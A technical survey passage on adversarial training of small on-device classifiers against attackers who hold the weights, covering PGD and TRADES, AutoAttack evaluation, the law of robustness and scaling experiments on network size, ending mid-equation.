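# Adversarial training of small on-device classifiers against attackers who hold the weights

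## The attacker who holds the weights, and how adversarial training works

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to answer correctly on inputs that someone has altered to fool it. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "stop sign", a file to "malware", or a sound to "wake word". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the answers are good. Researchers have known since 2013 that very small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network answer wrongly. They call such inputs adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the developer alters each input at every step to mislead the network as badly as possible, then corrects the weights on the altered version.

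Most research on adversarial training concerns large networks on data-centre hardware. The classifiers in phones, browsers, cameras and microcontrollers (the single-chip computers inside sensors and appliances) are far smaller, and anyone who owns the device also has a copy of the classifier. Leaderboard results for adversarial training do not establish how much it can protect such a small network against an attacker who has a copy.

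### The attacker's position

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI models on mobile devices, describes several ways an attacker can extract a classifier from a phone. Developers usually package a model as a file in one of a few standard formats, so anyone who unpacks the app can look for the file extension. Some developers encrypt the file, but the app must decrypt the model before running it, and an attacker with an instrumented phone can then copy it from memory. Other developers scramble the model's structure. One tool that does this, DynaMO, cut the extraction of weights from 98.76% to 52.52%. However, the scrambled model must still compute the original function for its legitimate user, and Huang and colleagues argue that this limits the whole approach, because an ordinary run exposes states from which an attacker can reconstruct the original. Audits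 are needed to establish how often extraction succeeds on real products, but a designer cannot count on it failing.

Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows how a cipher works. The same assumption is prudent for a shipped classifier, which, unlike a cipher, has no secret key. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that this attacker also knows everything about the defence except any random numbers it draws while it runs.

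The gradient is the most valuable thing an attacker gets from the weights. For each value in the input, it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the network's error, and how steeply. Mobile software normally leaves out the code for computing gradients because an app only needs the model's answers, but Huang and colleagues describe two tools, REOM and TIM, that rebuild a shipped model in a form that supports gradient computation. The attacker can also test altered inputs without a query limit and without being seen, whereas a company that runs its classifier on its own server can count queries and block suspicious accounts. Because every user has the same weights, an input that fools the attacker's copy should also fool the others until the developer ships a new model, apart from differences in how each device captures and prepares its input.

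Holding the model does not by itself let an attacker control the inputs to someone else's copy. Huang and colleagues consider control of the victim's inputs a strong and less practical assumption, since users of a phone app normally take their own photographs. That is a serious objection for an app that examines skin lesions, but it hardly applies to a malware scanner, because the attacker chooses every byte the scanner reads.

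The survey sorts existing defences into obfuscation, authorisation, trusted hardware and watermarking, all of which protect the weights or help to prove who owns them. Adversarial training is instead meant to make the classifier resist attacks even after its weights have leaked.

### The budget and the objective

An attacker who can change an input without limit can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a cat. A test of robustness therefore needs a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attack may make to an input. In most image experiments, the attack may raise or lower each colour value of each pixel by at most ε, a limit called an ℓ∞ bound. The usual budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs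 in 1,000 classes, it is usually 4/255.

Even a perturbation of 8/255 can change what a picture this small appears to show. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack within this budget. In their small sample, the original label no longer fit roughly one image in ten, so a classifier could get a perfect score on this test only by agreeing with labels that people reject.

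The objective that most later work uses comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct class, f_θ is the network with weights θ, and δ is the change the attacker adds to x. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. In this min-max objective, the inner maximum is the attacker's search for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the developer's search for weights that keep the average loss low even under that change.

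If the developer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough loss would be a guarantee, because no permitted change could produce a higher one. An exact solution is out of reach for all but small networks, so Mądry and colleagues studied how well an approximate search does. For individual test images, they started the search from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not find changes much worse than those their search finds. They acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out rare, isolated changes that would do more damage.

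### One step of projected gradient descent

The search in question is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step moves the input a little in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls it back if it has left the budget:

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size, and sign keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative. The projection Π takes any value more than ε from its original and resets it to the nearest permitted value.

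A classifier with two inputs shows the arithmetic. Let its score be 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, with a positive score meaning "safe" and any other score meaning "unsafe". The input (0.50, 0.60) is safe, and its score is 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the classifier is correct. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the gradient at this point is about (−1.70, +0.85). Its signs are (−1, +1), so lowering x₁ and raising x₂ will increase the loss. Let ε be 0.06 and α be 0.04.

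| Point | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.554 |
| After step 1 | 0.46 | 0.64 | +0.06 | 0.664 |
| After step 2, before projection | 0.42 | 0.68 | −0.18 | 0.787 |
| After step 2, with projection | 0.44 | 0.66 | −0.06 | 0.724 |

The second step moves both inputs 0.08 from where they began, which exceeds the budget, so the projection brings them back to a distance of 0.06. The score is still negative there, and the classifier now labels a safe input unsafe.

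For a linear classifier, the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single step of size ε would have reached the same corner. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In a neural network, the gradient changes direction as the input moves, so an attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

### The training loop, TRADES and the bill

For each batch of training inputs, the developer's code picks a random starting point within the budget, runs PGD against the current weights, and then makes an ordinary weight update on the altered inputs with their correct labels. In the example above, one such update at a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights from (4, −2) to about (4.02, −1.97) and the constant from −0.5 to about −0.45. The score of the unaltered input rises from 0.30 to 0.38, and the worst score that an attacker can force rises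 from −0.06 to +0.02, so the attack no longer works on this input. Updates rarely work this well with thousands of inputs, because a weight change that helps on some can hurt on others. Each update also changes the network, so the code must compute new attacks throughout training. Bartoldson and colleagues use a common setting of ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

The repairs reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) divides a classifier's errors under attack into two kinds: inputs it gets wrong even when unaltered, and inputs it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change makes it misclassify them. The two can conflict sharply, as the paper's toy example shows. Points are spread evenly along a line, and the true class flips at intervals of ε. A classifier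 that follows every flip makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can fool it on all of them. One that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the points, whether or not it is attacked.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second measures how far an attacker can push the network's output away from its output on that unaltered input, where D measures the disagreement between two sets of class probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Since the second term contains no label, a developer can also compute it on unlabelled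 data. The disagreement and its gradient are both zero at the starting input, so the code adds a little random noise to the input before the first step.

Zhang and colleagues varied β for ResNet-18, a network of about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 44.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6.0 points under attack and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by another 5.3, close to a one-for-one trade.

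Adversarial training also takes more computing time. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network from input to answer. An ordinary training step takes about three: one forward pass, plus a backward computation equivalent to two more that yields the weight updates. With TRADES and ten PGD steps, the total is 27, or nine times as many. Each PGD step needs one forward pass and a smaller backward computation equivalent to another, which makes 20. One more pass computes the output on the unaltered input. The loss then needs two forward passes and a double-sized backward computation equivalent to four. Without the TRADES term, the total is about 23.

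Replacing the ten attack steps with one reduces computation but can cause catastrophic overfitting, which Lin (2025) studies in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*. The network finds a shortcut that defeats the single-step attack used in training without becoming robust, and multi-step attacks then succeed against it.

The developer does this extra computation once, before release. On the device, an adversarially trained network does the same arithmetic as an ordinary network of the same architecture and uses the same memory and battery power. The device has to do more work only if robustness requires a larger network.

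### How to measure robustness, and how weak tests misled

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a given attack and budget, and the figure means little unless both are stated. The difference in clean accuracy between an adversarially trained network and a normally trained one is reported less often. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated it for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Among the 41 CIFAR-10 models that could be compared with a normally trained network of exactly the same architecture, adversarial training at 8/255 reduced clean accuracy by 7.9 points on average. On CIFAR-100, the average reduction was 14.0 points, though over only ten models.

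Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a poor attack can miss harmful changes that exist. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender must show that none does.

Defences most often seem stronger than they are because of gradient masking, in which harmful changes to the input still exist but the network's gradients don't help the attacker find them. Athalye and colleagues trace masking to operations that have no proper gradient, randomness in the defence, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back. The first cause matters for small devices because their networks often round numbers to 8-bit integers, and rounding has no useful gradient. An attacker can easily get around this by running the network forwards as it is and replacing the rounding with a similar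 smooth function on the way back. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masking. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry's version of adversarial training was not among the seven and kept 47% accuracy under attack.

Their paper also lists five warning signs of gradient masking, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones, or gradient-free attacks beating gradient-based ones. Later researchers took the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was not masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the five signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still mask its gradients.

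AutoAttack, now the standard test, came out of the same worry. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two ways plain PGD fails. Its fixed step size can be wrong for a given network, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes so flat when a network is extremely confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Multiplying a network's raw scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers.

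AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that flips the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

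Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a published 31.4% to 0%, although the cross-entropy attack alone left it at 89.5%. Two adversarially trained networks lost much less: Mądry's went from 47.0% to 44.0%, and a large TRADES network from 56.4% to 53.1%. A gap of about three points between PGD and AutoAttack figures is therefore unremarkable, while a gap of thirty is a sign of gradient masking. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and an attacker with more time can go beyond it.

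### The sizes in question

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, nearly all of them weights, and their count is the usual rough measure of its size. A microcontroller with a megabyte of free storage can hold at most about a million parameters at one byte each, and many networks for such chips are much smaller. Researchers use "small" and "tiny" loosely, but here a small network has up to about 12 million parameters and a tiny one has fewer than a million. The first three counts below follow from the published architectures with ten output classes. The WideResNet counts come from Bartoldson and colleagues. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width.

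| Network | Typical use | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8, from the MLPerf Tiny benchmark | Microcontrollers | about 0.08 million |
| MobileNetV2 | Phones | about 2.2 million |
| ResNet-18 | Robustness research on small networks | about 11.2 million |
| WideResNet-28-4 | Robustness research | 6 million |
| WideResNet-28-12 | Robustness research | 53 million |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Robustness leaderboards | 267 million |
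| WideResNet-82-16 | Robustness research at the largest scale | 316 million |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is a still deeper network, WideResNet-94-16, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Even the 82-layer version has about 28 times as many parameters as ResNet-18 and nearly 4,000 times as many as the microcontroller network. Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that a network needs far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

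## Theory: how large a network must be to be robust

Mądry and colleagues explain why robustness takes capacity with a drawing of two classes of points on a plane, separated by a straight line. They draw a square around each point to show all the inputs an attacker can reach within the budget, and the line cuts through several squares. A boundary that crosses none of the squares has to bend around them, and a network needs more parameters to represent a bent boundary than a straight one.

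If the boundary is straight, the score is linear, and an attacker with budget ε can lower it by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier two-input example that is 0.06 × 6 = 0.36, more than the starting score of 0.30. With thousands of pixels the sum has thousands of terms, so invisible changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in the score. We can't conclude anything about real data from the drawing, because a straight line also separates the squares if the classes lie far enough apart.

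### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, formalize this intuition as a theorem. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If a score is +1 at some input and the Lipschitz constant is L, an attacker must move that input by at least 1/L to bring the score to zero, so a smaller L guarantees robustness to larger changes.

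By the classical rule of thumb, a model needs about n parameters to fit n data points. Bubeck and Sellke prove that it needs about nd parameters to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of dimensions of the input. More exactly, if a network with p parameters fits its training data better than the noise in the labels should allow, then, up to logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ (m/σ) · √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the noise level, the part of the labels' variation that the inputs do not explain, and m is how far the squared training error falls below σ². The theorem's main assumptions are that the weights are not extremely large, that the noise is greater than zero, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on nearly all of the data. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property, as do points spread evenly over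 a sphere or a cube, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry the function is nearly constant, so either the region where it equals +1 or the region where it equals −1 has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms, so the chance that any of them fits is at most exp(p − nd/L²). That chance is negligible unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

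The bound is nearly tight. Bubeck and Sellke show this by placing a smooth bump on each training point, with the point's label as its height. The sum of the bumps fits the data, has a bounded Lipschitz constant on typical high-dimensional data, and uses n(d + 1) parameters.

### What the law gives for a three-million-parameter network

Applying the law to real images requires a value for d. The number of pixels is only an upper limit, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Bubeck and Sellke therefore use an "effective dimension", and they call the exercise highly speculative. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 and 10 million. They compare this with the networks of Mądry and colleagues, which became robust on MNIST somewhere between 0.2 and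 3 million parameters. The classical rule would have given tens of thousands of parameters.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The estimate is based on 14 million images with about 200,000 values each, and on a guess that the effective dimension is roughly 100 times smaller than 200,000. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. The paper suggests that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because nobody has trained a large enough one.

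The table gives √(nd/p) for a network of 3 million parameters, about the size of a phone classifier, and for the 80,000-parameter microcontroller network. For ImageNet, it uses d = 40, an estimate that Bubeck and Sellke cite from another study, and d = 2,000, one hundredth of the input size.

| Training set | Effective d | nd | √(nd/p) at 3 million | √(nd/p) at 0.08 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
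| MNIST, low estimate | 15 | 0.9 million | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| MNIST, high estimate | 150 | 9 million | 1.7 | 11 |
| ImageNet, cited estimate | 40 | 560 million | 14 | 84 |
| ImageNet, one hundredth of input size | 2,000 | 28 billion | 97 | 592 |

The law does not rule out robustness for the phone-sized network on handwritten digits, but on ImageNet the same network is far too small under either estimate. The choice of d still matters a great deal. With d at 40, nd is 0.56 billion, and the robust ImageNet networks of 2021 were already about large enough. Bubeck and Sellke warn, however, that data confined to a small region can behave as though they had more dimensions, so 40 may be too low.

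These numbers leave out the factor m/σ, which is never larger than σ. If the noise level σ² is 0.02, in line with Bubeck and Sellke's reading of it as a couple of percent of error on MNIST, every entry shrinks at least sevenfold. The constants shrink the entries further. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the theorem with every constant written out, though not optimised. For data with an isoperimetric constant of 1, the 3-million-parameter network and the largest ImageNet estimate, the formula gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of less than 0.1. Any function that fits differing labels on typical data has a constant of about 1 or more, so this bound is no constraint. The law is good evidence about how the required size grows with n and d, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular network is too small.

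### Where the assumptions give way

The law applies only to networks that fit their training data below the noise level. A network that gives the same answer to every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up doing this. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer could also avoid the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. A small classifier can therefore be smooth if it doesn't fit the hardest training examples, but it will be less accurate.

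Most of the strength of the law of robustness comes from assuming isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removes that assumption and obtains much weaker bounds. Peter reports one as having the form √(n/p), without the factor d, and the other as having the form n^(1/d), without p. For the 3-million-parameter network on ImageNet, √(n/p) is about 2.2, and n^(1/d) with d = 40 is about 1.5. The factor of d makes the law so demanding, but it depends on photographs satisfying isoperimetry in the strong form, which nobody has shown. Peter closes part of this gap by proving that a weaker kind of concentration is enough for the original rate, provided p is not too large compared with n.

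The law is also stated for Euclidean distance, whereas most image experiments limit the change to each pixel. Bubeck and Sellke believe a version holds for the per-pixel limit, but they do not prove it.

Bubeck and Sellke show that distilling or pruning a large network relaxes the bound on the resulting small one by a logarithmic factor at most. Distillation trains a small network (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). Pruning deletes connections, and the bound then depends on the number of weights that remain. Peter reports that Kumar, Luo and Sellke refined this in 2024 by adding to that number the information about the data contained in the choice of deleted connections. A robust teacher may still help a small student in practice, because the theorem limits what the student can represent, and ordinary training may leave it well short of that limit.

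One version of the bound is lower for deeper, narrower networks with the same number of parameters. This advantage nearly disappears when the product of the layers' largest amplification factors stays moderate, as many training methods try to ensure.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

A Lipschitz constant describes a network's scores better than its decisions. If a developer multiplies all the scores by ten, the constant rises tenfold and no answer changes. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore work with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. They consider a finite set F of classifiers, suppose that one of them beats, on its training data, the lowest error rate that any member of F has on new data, and show under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions that its average distance to the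 boundary is at most of order

√( log|F| / (nd) )

or of order 1/√d, if that is larger. The result requires log|F| to be at least n. Since log|F| is roughly the number of parameters, the size needed for a stable fit is again about nd.

This version suits on-device classifiers because it covers quantised networks directly, and the number of possible quantised networks is easy to bound. One megabyte of weights is 8 million bits, so for a given architecture it can encode at most 2^8,000,000 different classifiers, whether it holds one million 8-bit weights or eight million binary ones. The natural logarithm of that number is about 5.5 million. With 100,000 training images of effective dimension 40, nd is 4 million, so one megabyte is about enough. With effective dimension 400, one megabyte is too small by a factor of seven, which lowers the ceiling on the average distance by a factor of about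 2.7 compared with a network of adequate size.

The average distance from inputs to the decision boundary can be misleading, because a classifier may keep most inputs far from the boundary and still leave a third of them right beside it, and the attacker will choose from that third.

### From the training set to new inputs

The law concerns training error, but a device owner cares about error on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies it for squared error. No predictor can have an expected error below σ² on new data, so a predictor whose training error is below σ² must do worse on new data than in training. If it is also smooth enough for the perturbation radius, the gap remains when both errors are measured under attack. The paper uses this to derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz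 constant. Over all smooth functions, the bound has the same n^(1/d) form as that of Wu and colleagues. Among functions with low error on the whole distribution, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius, and for a fixed radius it stops growing as n increases.

More and colleagues state that their argument does not depend on the number of parameters, and that this dependence returns only with an added assumption such as isoperimetry. Their link between the law and robust accuracy on new data therefore does not yet imply anything about network size. It also concerns squared error, whereas practice uses classification, and they leave experiments to later work.

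*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) examines how large a network must be to be robust on new inputs. It first shows that robustness is easier to achieve on the training set. If the two classes are well separated, a network with about Nd parameters can classify N training points of dimension d correctly under every permitted change. Doing so for every such training set requires at least about √(Nd) parameters. For MNIST, counting all 784 pixels, these limits are about 47 million and 7,000 parameters, and a 3-million-parameter network lies between them.

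Robustness on new inputs can require a network exponentially large in the input dimension d. Li and colleagues lay out a grid of points on a flat surface in d dimensions and move each point a tiny distance up or down according to its class, with the classes assigned at random. A linear classifier that checks only the up-or-down coordinate is always right. But the attacker's budget is larger than that tiny distance, so the attacker can erase the signal, and a robust classifier has to ignore that coordinate and store the class of nearly every grid point separately. With ten positions along each of the other d − 1 directions, that is 10^(d−1) arbitrary labels. The number of points a standard ReLU network can label in every possible way grows only polynomially with its size, so the network must be exponentially large in d. The same holds for any model family with that polynomial limit. Li and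 colleagues credit Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity* (2019) with an earlier result in this direction, that a robust classifier can exist and still be exponentially more complex than a non-robust one.

Real images are unlikely to resemble a grid with random labels. Li and colleagues allow for this by considering data on a smooth surface with intrinsic dimension k, much smaller than d, and the exponent then depends on k. Their upper and lower bounds are too far apart to help a designer. For MNIST-sized inputs with k = 15 and classes 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, the lower bound is about 11 parameters, leaving out the unspecified constants. The upper bound, for an attacker whose budget is a quarter of the distance between the classes, is more than 10^45, even with the most favourable reading of its exponent. Any network that fits on a device falls between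 the two. Li and colleagues conjecture that practical networks have low robust accuracy more because of limited expressive power than because of poor training algorithms, but their theorems establish this only for the worst case.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

A simple case shows how accuracy on unaltered inputs can conflict with accuracy under attack. Let one feature of the input be +1 or −1 and agree with the label 90% of the time. Let 10,000 other features each have a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their average matches the label more than 99.8% of the time, so a classifier that uses it is nearly perfect. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.03 can shift all the weak features until they carry no information. No classifier can then do better than 90%. A classifier that keeps 90% accuracy under attack has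 to rely on the first feature, and it gives up most of the extra accuracy that the weak features provide on unaltered inputs.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) and the TRADES paper (Zhang et al.) both prove that accuracy and robustness conflict for particular data distributions. In the TRADES toy example, the conflict arises because the data leave no gap between the classes. It does not follow from the paper's split of robust error into two parts, which holds for every classifier and allows both parts to be zero.

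Yang and colleagues objected in 2020 that real datasets are not like this. As Li and colleagues report, they found that images of different classes usually lie much further apart than the attacker's budget. In that case a robust and accurate classifier exists. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closer class:

f(x) = (distance to B − distance to A) / (distance to A + distance to B)

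If the classes are at least 2s apart, no change smaller than s alters the answer. Yang and colleagues concluded that the poor results come from existing training methods, not from anything inherent in the data. Their observation undermines arguments based on examples in which the classes touch. However, we can infer little about the inputs between a dataset's images from the distances between those images, and Bartoldson and colleagues' test with people suggests that some of those inputs no longer fit the original label.

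Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness also does not apply if classes never overlap, because every input then has one correct label and the noise is zero. They accept this limit because, without noise, the network family might contain a smooth classifier that makes no errors. Mislabelled training images add some noise, but perhaps only a little.

Li and colleagues reply that a robust classifier can exist without being small. To compute the formula above exactly, a device would need to store something close to a copy of both classes. Their grid example is also well separated, because neighbouring points are far apart compared with the budget. A tiny linear classifier is accurate on that data, but only an enormous network is robust. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness can therefore come from a network's small size, even on data where a large network could have both.

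Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism for this. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units by letting features share directions. Sharing does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can nudge many of them together and corrupt the one that matters. They trained toy models to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit. In one comparison, interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust model as in the robust one. If this carries over to classifiers, a robust network can store fewer features, and a small network has few it can do without.

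Their evidence from real networks is thinner. They cannot measure superposition in an image classifier, so they trained a second network to separate its activations into features, and found that the separation worked better on adversarially trained classifiers. They describe the classifiers as ResNet-18, but the layer widths they list, 256 to 2,048, are those of the larger ResNet-50.

### Classifiers with few classes

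Many on-device classifiers choose between only two answers, such as "person" and "no person", but none of these theorems implies that they need less capacity. Li and colleagues prove their exponential bound for two classes, and von Berg and colleagues also work mainly with two. Peter extends the law of robustness to outputs with K components. His bound does not depend on K under one measure of smoothness and is weaker by a factor of √K under the usual measure, so neither version implies that a two-class network needs less capacity than one with more classes.

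Merging classes never makes robust classification harder on the same inputs, because relabelling the answers of a robust ten-class network gives a robust two-class network of the same size. Merging can make the problem much easier if the merged classes lie further apart. In the general upper bound of Li and colleagues, doubling the distance between classes, with the attacker's budget fixed at a quarter of the old distance, divides the network size that suffices for robustness by 3^d.

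## Experiments that vary network size under adversarial training

The theoretical bounds are too loose to determine how large a particular network should be, so several groups have measured the effect of size directly. They train several sizes of one type of network against the same attack and compare the results.

### A digit classifier that kept doubling

Mądry and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 2017, on the MNIST handwritten digits. Their smallest network has two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), followed by a layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and units. If the convolutions preserve the image's width and height, the smallest network has about 13,000 parameters, and each doubling roughly quadruples that number. Four doublings give the network used in their main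 MNIST experiments, which has about 3.3 million parameters.

They trained the networks on unaltered digits, on digits altered by the one-step FGSM attack, and on digits altered by PGD. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under ordinary training, larger networks were somewhat harder to fool with a one-step attack. Training against FGSM with this limit gave no protection against PGD.

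When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer to every image, although the same networks learned to read digits under normal training. A network that ignores its input and assigns each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, which no attack can raise. If every more informative setting of a small network's weights has a worst-case loss above 2.3, training to minimise the worst-case loss will produce this constant output. Larger networks did not collapse in this way, and their loss on attacked images fell steadily with size. The 3.3-million-parameter network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper.

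The networks that collapsed are the same size as many microcontroller classifiers, so those classifiers could also collapse when trained against PGD. However, the result comes from a single dataset with a very large perturbation budget, and a smaller budget makes training easier. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared only two sizes, a standard ResNet and a version with ten times as many filters per layer. The wider one fitted the attacked images better.

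### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of size over a much wider range. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 images that other models had generated. By using generated images, they could vary the amount of training data from 5 to 100 million images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. They used seven sets of generated images and measured the quality of each by FID, a standard score for how far generated images are from real ones. Zero is a perfect match, and their best set scored 1.65.

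To the results they fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss from the network being too small, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from having too little data. The third, E′, remains however large N and D become. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. E′ and B′ depend on image quality, with E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16 and B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28. L is the TRADES loss. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is almost exactly 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one point lower.

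Both exponents are small, so returns diminish quickly. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the first term by only 15%, and halving that term takes about 18 times as many. According to the formula, a 6-million-parameter network scores about 7 points lower under attack than a 316-million-parameter one trained on the same images.

The formula can also be used to choose N and D for a fixed amount of training computation, which is proportional to N × D. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the previous best model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, they trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point better than the larger model, and 93.11% on unaltered images. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters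 and 500 million training images, reached 73.71% under attack and 93.68% without it.

The last term limits accuracy to about 90% (E′ = 0.48), even with perfect images, infinite data and an infinitely large network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance on this test would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

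Their test with people was an attempt to explain why the ceiling is below 100%. The team took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network and showed the altered versions to three team members and GPT-4. The three people recognised about 64% of them on average, roughly 25 points fewer than when they saw the same images unaltered. If people recognised all the other altered test images, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four viewers could identify the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

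The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on three researchers and on images the attack generated to fool a network. Invalid images also explain little of a small network's failure, since they make up about 7% of the test set and the small networks in the comparisons below fail on half of it or more.

### The size below which more data cannot help

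A developer who needs a small network can make up for some of the missing parameters with more training data. Bartoldson and colleagues give an equation for the exchange. Suppose N* and D* are the best choice for some amount of computation, and the developer wants a network of size ω_N · N* with the same loss. The training set must then grow by the factor

ω_D = ( 1 − (ω_N^(−α) − 1) · (A/N*^α) / (B′/D*^β) )^(−1/β)

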